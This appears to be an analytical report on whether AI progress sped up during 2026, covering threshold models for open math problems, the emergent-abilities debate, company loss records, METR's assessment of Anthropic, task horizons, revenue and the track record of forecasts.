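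The percentages also assume that the logistic curve holds far below the range where benchmarks have tested it. A curve based on the normal distribution, scaled to match the logistic curve in the middle, gives far lower chances for distant problems. With that curve, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about two in a million at ten units, 2% at seven and 81% at five. The jump is even sharper, but the percentages in the table could be badly wrong for a real problem.

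### How many problems fall each year

Steady growth in ability can make the yearly number of solved problems rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, and each year AI can solve problems three units harder than the year before. In one case, the difficulties are spread evenly over 30 units. In the other, they follow a bell curve centred 15 units beyond what AI can solve now, with a standard deviation of five units.

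| Year | Solved if spread evenly | Solved if on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 28 |
| 3 | 100 | 79 |
| 4 | 100 | 159 |
| 5 | 100 | 226 |
| 6 | 100 | 226 |
| 7 | 100 | 159 |

On the bell curve, the number of solutions quadruples in the second year and almost triples in the third. AI's ability grows at the same pace throughout, but an observer after the third year could easily conclude that AI was accelerating. The number of solutions then levels off and falls because AI has passed the difficulty at which problems are most common.

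A steadily improving AI should solve few open problems at first, because mathematicians have already solved most of the problems they cared about and could solve. While the AI is weaker than they are, it can solve little except neglected problems. Once it matches them, it can start to solve the many problems that were just too hard for people. The order of events in 2026 fits this explanation, since AI began with little-studied Erdős problems and later solved famous ones. But companies also became more ambitious over the year, which could have produced the same order.

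A model can also start solving many problems at once because they depend on the same skill. Lizka gives the example of a model that suddenly solves 60 more FrontierMath problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that 60 similar problems required. The total score would be the same in either case, so one has to look at the problems to tell which happened.

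### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar debate a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply. The paper concluded that extrapolating from the scores of smaller models could not predict such abilities.

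*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes sudden jumps in measured ability to the scoring method. If a model gets each digit right with probability q, and the digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability q⁵. As q rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Scoring answers by the number of wrong digits would show a much smoother improvement.

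"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden improvements come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Giving credit for partly correct answers made the sudden improvement gradual. Even under strict scoring, adding many more test questions showed that the smallest models did better than chance, at success rates too low for the earlier, smaller tests to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

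All-or-nothing scoring suits proofs, however, because one false step can make the whole argument worthless. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time produces a correct proof about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. A small and perhaps predictable improvement in each step therefore produces a real difference in results.

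Scoring did not explain every case either. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring caused the jumps, and found that on six tasks, smaller models gave increasing probability to the right answer while their scores were still near chance. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also did not think the 2023 paper had fully ruled out emergence.

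*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) then tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using two measures that change gradually, including the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Both measures began to improve only once prediction error had fallen below a certain level, so the threshold was not just a product of strict scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews this work and a different explanation by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposed new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

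*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with each size trained ten times from different random starting points. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to, even though the average prediction error fell smoothly throughout training. The timing of these jumps varied between runs.

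Sudden changes of this kind may still be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for an internal component that usually forms before the ability to continue repeated patterns. The time at which it formed predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability almost perfectly, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. Prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave almost no advance warning. The method requires knowing which component to look for, and nobody knows which one that would be for proving theorems.

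Strict scoring caused many of the reported jumps, but some abilities do arise suddenly inside a model whose average performance improves smoothly. The evidence for these sudden changes comes mostly from models thousands of times smaller than current ones, so it is stronger evidence that abilities can arise this way than that they did in 2026.

### What thresholds cannot explain

When an AI can solve a problem only after its ability passes a threshold, the result appears suddenly, however the ability grew. An AI that gains ten units of ability over ten years crosses the same thresholds as one that gains them in one year, so the threshold model can't show whether ability grew steadily or accelerated. It also doesn't explain why ability grew.

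The threshold model also doesn't explain why results in fluid dynamics, number theory, quantum computing and optimization all came within three months. If the difficulties of these problems were unrelated, we would expect the solutions to be more spread out. Something probably affected all the fields at once, such as much better models, larger budgets or a decision by companies to try famous problems. The threshold model is compatible with each of these explanations.

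This flexibility is a weakness because, once a problem is solved, one can always say that it was just beyond the reach of earlier models. That claim can be tested only if someone estimates the problem's difficulty in advance or measures how close earlier models came to solving it. A single number for difficulty also leaves out human help, such as the months that Levent Alpöge spent guiding Claude towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

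*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, says that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds under different scoring methods, subsets of questions and prompts, and if researchers can identify a mechanism. Researchers have hardly begun to make these checks for open problems.

### Rerunning older models

The most direct test is to give older models the problems that newer ones have solved, with equal budgets, and count the successes. This would also answer Erik Hoel's objection that companies don't show that their older models would have failed. The 2023 study set a precedent by adding test questions, which revealed low success rates that had looked like zero.

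Under the threshold model with a steepness of 0.26, if GPT-6 Astra solves a set of problems in half of its attempts, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about seven ECI points lower, should solve them in about 13% of attempts, and GPT-5 in 0.7%. GPT-5 would then have a 97% chance of solving one such problem at least once in 500 attempts. At $100 an attempt, that would cost $50,000.

If the success rates rose gradually from model to model, as predicted, thresholds would explain the sudden results well. If GPT-5 and its early successors failed on nearly every problem and one later model succeeded often, that would suggest a new ability. The steepness may well differ from 0.26, so a gradual rise matters more than these exact percentages.

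A fair test would need some precautions:

- The models must have no internet access, since the solutions are now public. Models trained before the solutions appeared can't have memorized them.
- The prompt must not reveal whether a conjecture is true or that anyone has settled it. Including some problems that are still unsolved would help to hide this.
- The newer model must try again too. Its original success may have been lucky, and choosing only problems that it solved would make it look better than it is.
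- The researchers should report results for equal computation and for equal cost. Otherwise, a fall in prices could look like a gain in ability.

The existing evidence comes close to such a test but is too limited to settle the question. On FrontierMath Erdős, where every model had the same budget, GPT-6 Astra initially solved two problems and four other recent models solved none. A model with half of Astra's success rate would solve one on average, and would solve none more than a third of the time. Xiao Ma's reproduction of the unit distance disproof with GPT-5.5 Pro relied on a hint.

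Outside researchers could run the test now on any older models that companies still offer, but not for the strongest cases, because only the companies can run the unreleased models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

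## Records of AI use inside the companies that build it

Only the AI companies know in detail how they build and use their models. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released some of this information. Most of it concerns the companies' own work rather than public benchmarks or famous problems, but outsiders can check very little of it.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model sees the first three words, and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate." Repeating this for every token gives the loss:

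loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the average loss, which is about 2.8 here. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's loss record on November 22 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. Pachocki acknowledged that the record shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving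 open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Converting these losses into probabilities makes them easier to picture:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| First models to solve open problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the code is private. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic measures loss on different code, so the two companies' numbers aren't comparable.

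Kaplan also points out that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index in Kaplan's post. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with o3, which scores 149 at roughly the same loss. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress that does not appear in the loss record.

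Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress the loss record misses. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best ECI scores, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If OpenAI's models are similar, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the loss record captures only about half of their progress.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

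*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite. They describe loss with a formula like this one:

loss = E + A ÷ Cᵃ

C is the computation used for training, and A and a are constants. E is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, because some of any text is unpredictable. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage every year. For example, if that part starts at 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year, it falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. Steady growth in computation therefore makes loss fall more and more slowly.

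Better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, and Kaplan writes that they have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. But a sevenfold change is hard to explain even with both. If their combined effect had been growing threefold a year, its growth would have had to rise to about 2,000-fold a year (3⁷). If it had been growing 1.5-fold a year, the rise would have been to about 17-fold (1.5⁷), which is much easier to believe. The ratio therefore makes most sense if OpenAI's pretraining had almost stopped improving before 2026.

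Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation for the fast progress that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with computing power it had been unable to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The timing fits, and gw reasonably argues that other explanations have to do better than this one. The explanation also implies that the fast rate may not last,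 because a company can catch up only once.

Part of the change may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress before 2026 would look too slow. Raschka mentions that companies adjust the amount of code in the training text. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better but might not improve as much at anything else.

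Loss and the ECI also began improving faster at different times. The index rose faster from 2024, while loss hardly changed. When loss later began to fall quickly, the index stayed near its trend for months. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, so a model that predicts single tokens better may not get the same benefit from long reasoning.

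### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

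METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

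The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR's estimates of the speed-up depend on which models it counts and how it fits the trend:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

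METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well, though that increase is further from a doubling.

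METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that the gains from reasoning models reached Anthropic late. nostalgebraist also points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents of that time were too weak. METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains the pace are redacted, so readers can assess its estimate of the speed of progress but largely can't check the 80% figure.

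Anthropic's statements show how much redaction can leave out. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

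### How far the models still depend on researchers

The pace of progress could double while AI still relies on people. METR made this point in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. At the time, METR judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development on its own in key fields. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

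An Anthropic chart sorts the company's research tasks by how much of the work AI does. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that 0% of tasks were at the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy. OpenAI also reported less than full autonomy. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a model.

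Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because much of their work lies between the tasks that anyone can specify. He cites software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but deliver new versions only moderately faster. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs.

However, if AI really has doubled progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment.

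- Better models come from both better algorithms and more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
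- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace now takes more, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result. But such self-reports have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report provided little evidence because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Cotra also assumes the doubling, so the resulting figure shows what METR's estimate would imply and can't help confirm it.

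### How long a real task the models complete

OpenAI's data on its own work come closest to a time horizon for real jobs. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on November 18, covers how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

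In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued against runaway self-improvement in an essay called *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* In November, he used OpenAI's data and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to test forecasts based on METR's chart. He converted ECI scores into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate and divided them by the companies' internal horizons. He did the same with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress.

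| Estimated 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From the best ECI score on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last estimate was 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The top row is the fairest comparison, because the bottom row compares the companies' everyday models with the best existing model.

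Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted. The widening matters more for the pace of progress than the size of the gap does.

OpenAI and Google each measured their own staff's work, and outsiders cannot access the tasks. Anthropic has not released comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

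### Objections to Naam's comparison

Naam's addendum answers three objections of very different strength. One, which Naam is right to reject, is that the ECI is a poor basis for estimating time horizons. At the usual rate of five index points per doubling, a 33-fold gap equals about 25 points, more than separated GPT-4 from GPT-5, and an error that large is unlikely. METR's direct figure of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra leads to a similar gap. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of that, as in METR's original paper, it is about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

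Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data. That could affect the bottom row of the table but not the top one, which compares like with like. The company's lead on the ECI has also never been close to 25 points, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's best score in November.

The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. Some real requests fail however capable the model is, for example because they leave out essential information or need a system that the agent can't use. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible in this way. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed at 94% of the rest. With the steepness typical of METR's curves, that cuts its 80% horizon to one-fifth of its length, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third. Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to about 7. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, the model would have no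 80% horizon.

OpenAI's data suggest that many of its agents' failures have little to do with task length. A model with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a typical METR curve should complete about 28% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Their success rate therefore seems to fall unusually slowly as tasks get longer. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may cover different mixes of tasks.

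The short horizons are the right numbers for a manager deciding what to delegate, because the reason a task fails makes no difference to that decision. They are a much poorer guide to how capable the models are.

Impossible tasks can't explain the slow growth, though, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizon by the same factor in June and October. Harder tasks could explain it, since OpenAI said in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down measured success even as the models improved. The period is also short. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would have grown only about 2.2-fold in those four months, so the gap widened by roughly a factor of two.

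### Revenue and compute prices

Outsiders can also look for indirect signs of faster progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written by Benjamin Todd in spring 2026, reviews several. Todd's favourite was revenue, because it is hard to manipulate and customers presumably pay more for AI that does more for them. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

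Steady growth at each company could have produced this apparent acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Anthropic did grow much faster than usual in the first quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 81-fold, but Todd thought a shortage of computing power would soon slow it.

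The price of renting AI chips seemed to be changing direction. It had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Companies should be willing to pay more for a chip if models can do more valuable work on it. Todd estimated that a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run ten GPT-5-level workers, so prices had a lot of room to rise. But a temporary shortage would also raise prices, and Todd could not rule out a brief effect from new coding tools.

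Todd doubted that AI was yet speeding up research enough to matter much. Anthropic staff had reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true speedup at about 1.6 times. Todd estimated that this would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's rule gives nearly the same answer, since the square root of 1.6 is about 1.3 and progress also depends on training computation. METR's estimate for October is far higher, so either AI's contribution grew very quickly during 2026 or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

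### Which records favour a faster rate

METR's assessment is the best evidence for a faster rate, because outsiders saw the underlying data and the published index scores partly support their conclusion. The assessment applies to one company and to well-specified tasks, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests a smaller change across the industry. OpenAI's loss record also favours a faster rate, at least in pretraining. It is weak evidence that AI progress as a whole is seven times faster, because reinforcement learning brought rapid gains in the years before 2026, when the loss record shows slow progress. The record does support Cunningham and Rush's suggestion that companies keep some training improvements secret, which public optimization records would miss.

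The internal task horizons suggest slower growth on everyday research work, but they cover only four months, and the mix of tasks changed during that time. Each company's revenue up to spring 2026 fits steady growth about as well as it fits an acceleration, and compute prices could support either reading. On balance, the companies' records make it likely that model development sped up during 2026, probably by less than a factor of two across the industry. They are much weaker evidence that the models' usefulness in ordinary work has grown at the same pace.

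## How forecasts have fared and how to weigh the evidence

People forecast AI progress mainly by extending a trend or by picking an achievement and estimating when AI will reach it. Many of these forecasts have now reached their target dates, and they are a fairer test than explanations written after the event.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI later helped analyse the answers from 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

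| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

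The benchmark forecasts were good. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. Many people assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. On Cybench, some participants had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

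Beliefs about the long run made little difference. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as everyone else.

Broader groups have done worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability, and the experts 24.6%, to the results that AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad. Across all 38 questions that had come due, including some on climate and weapons, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of those questions were about things that hardly changed, which favored the formula.

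Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, found a similar pattern in an earlier tournament with prize money. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months.

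Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, close to what Todd had expected for 2030. Most of the panel had forecast even lower scores. AI Digest's readers had made a much better forecast months earlier, so a lack of data can't explain the panel's error.

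Todd blames two mistakes. One was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on a steady climb it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The other was to aim halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 11-fold in two years, and if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. A forecast in the middle, 26-fold, limits the worst possible error but will be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 whichever trend continues.

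Ajeya Cotra made the same compromise in January 2026. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

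The March correction looks much more accurate than the original January forecast. METR's November update gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a time horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. At METR's latest doubling time, that would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December. The January median would then be too low by a factor of 3.5, and the March figure slightly too high. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

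Cotra had also forecast ten milestones, five with an 80% chance of arriving by the end of the year and five with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status in mid-August:

| Field | Task given 80% | Task given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon at a ten-year-old's level: yes | Slay the Spire 2 at the level of a top player with 50 hours' practice: no |
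| Organizing | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival: no |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably | A ten-hour text adventure of high quality: no |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: yes | A paper for a top journal: yes for the mathematics, doubtful for the writing |

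Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August it had completed roughly three easier tasks and one harder one, so the total was only somewhat ahead of schedule. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecast, while organizing a wedding was still as far off as Cotra had expected. Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI.

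AI 2027, the best-known scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the overall pace of progress but underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities in their scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

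### How much one release should change a forecast

Ryan Greenblatt revised the same forecast in both directions within a year. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He also thought larger-scale reinforcement learning might bring a time horizon of eight hours by summer 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

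After GPT-5, Redwood Research's Greenblatt lowered the 25% estimate to 15%. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, so progress was somewhat faster than before but without a very large jump. Greenblatt expected them to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, starting from GPT-5, time horizons would reach 40 hours in July 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached that length about ten months earlier.

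In spring 2026 Greenblatt's estimate for the end of 2028 rose to just under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives several reasons, including that models had beaten his expectations twice in a row. He had also watched AI write programs that would take people months or years. He estimated that time horizons were about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected them to be four times as long.

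The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, changed its dates even more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the required time horizon at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, so the faster trend probably accounts for most of the change.

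In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then they had come to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon full automation of coding would require, or whether any finite one would be enough.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They all now expect that a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

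Other people also changed their views, though many sceptics did not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked in 2025 why AI had made no discoveries, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

These revisions suggest that one release is good evidence about the next few months but poor evidence about the next few years. Cotra was right to quadruple a forecast due within the year because of a single model. Greenblatt's forecast was due in more than three years, and he reversed his cut after about seven months. The AI Digest survey shows a similar error. Its median FrontierMath forecast became more accurate after OpenAI announced o3 but overshot slightly, going from about 30% too low to about 10% too high. The 2027 dates could share this problem, since the largest single reason for them is METR's report on one company, and much of that report is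 hidden from readers.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdko took GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027, whose curve reached four hours by the end of that year. The scenario did predict four hours too early, but Todd reports that the 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026, eight months before most forecasters expected, so GPT-5's result was a poor reason to expect slow growth.

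### Forecasts about open problems

Almost everyone who forecast when a famous problem would be solved was wrong, usually by expecting the solution too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of estimates from more than 1,000 AI researchers. LEAP's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Several other forecasts appear in *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects public statements and grades those whose deadlines have passed.

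| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median): AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem by about 2054 | 2024 | Navier–Stokes in September 2026, 28 years earlier |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance of a Millennium problem in 2025 | 2024 | None in 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: a Millennium problem perhaps a year and a half away | Early 2025 | Right to within a few months, though OpenAI solved it |
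| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | 2025 | Roughly right |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2025 | About two years too late |
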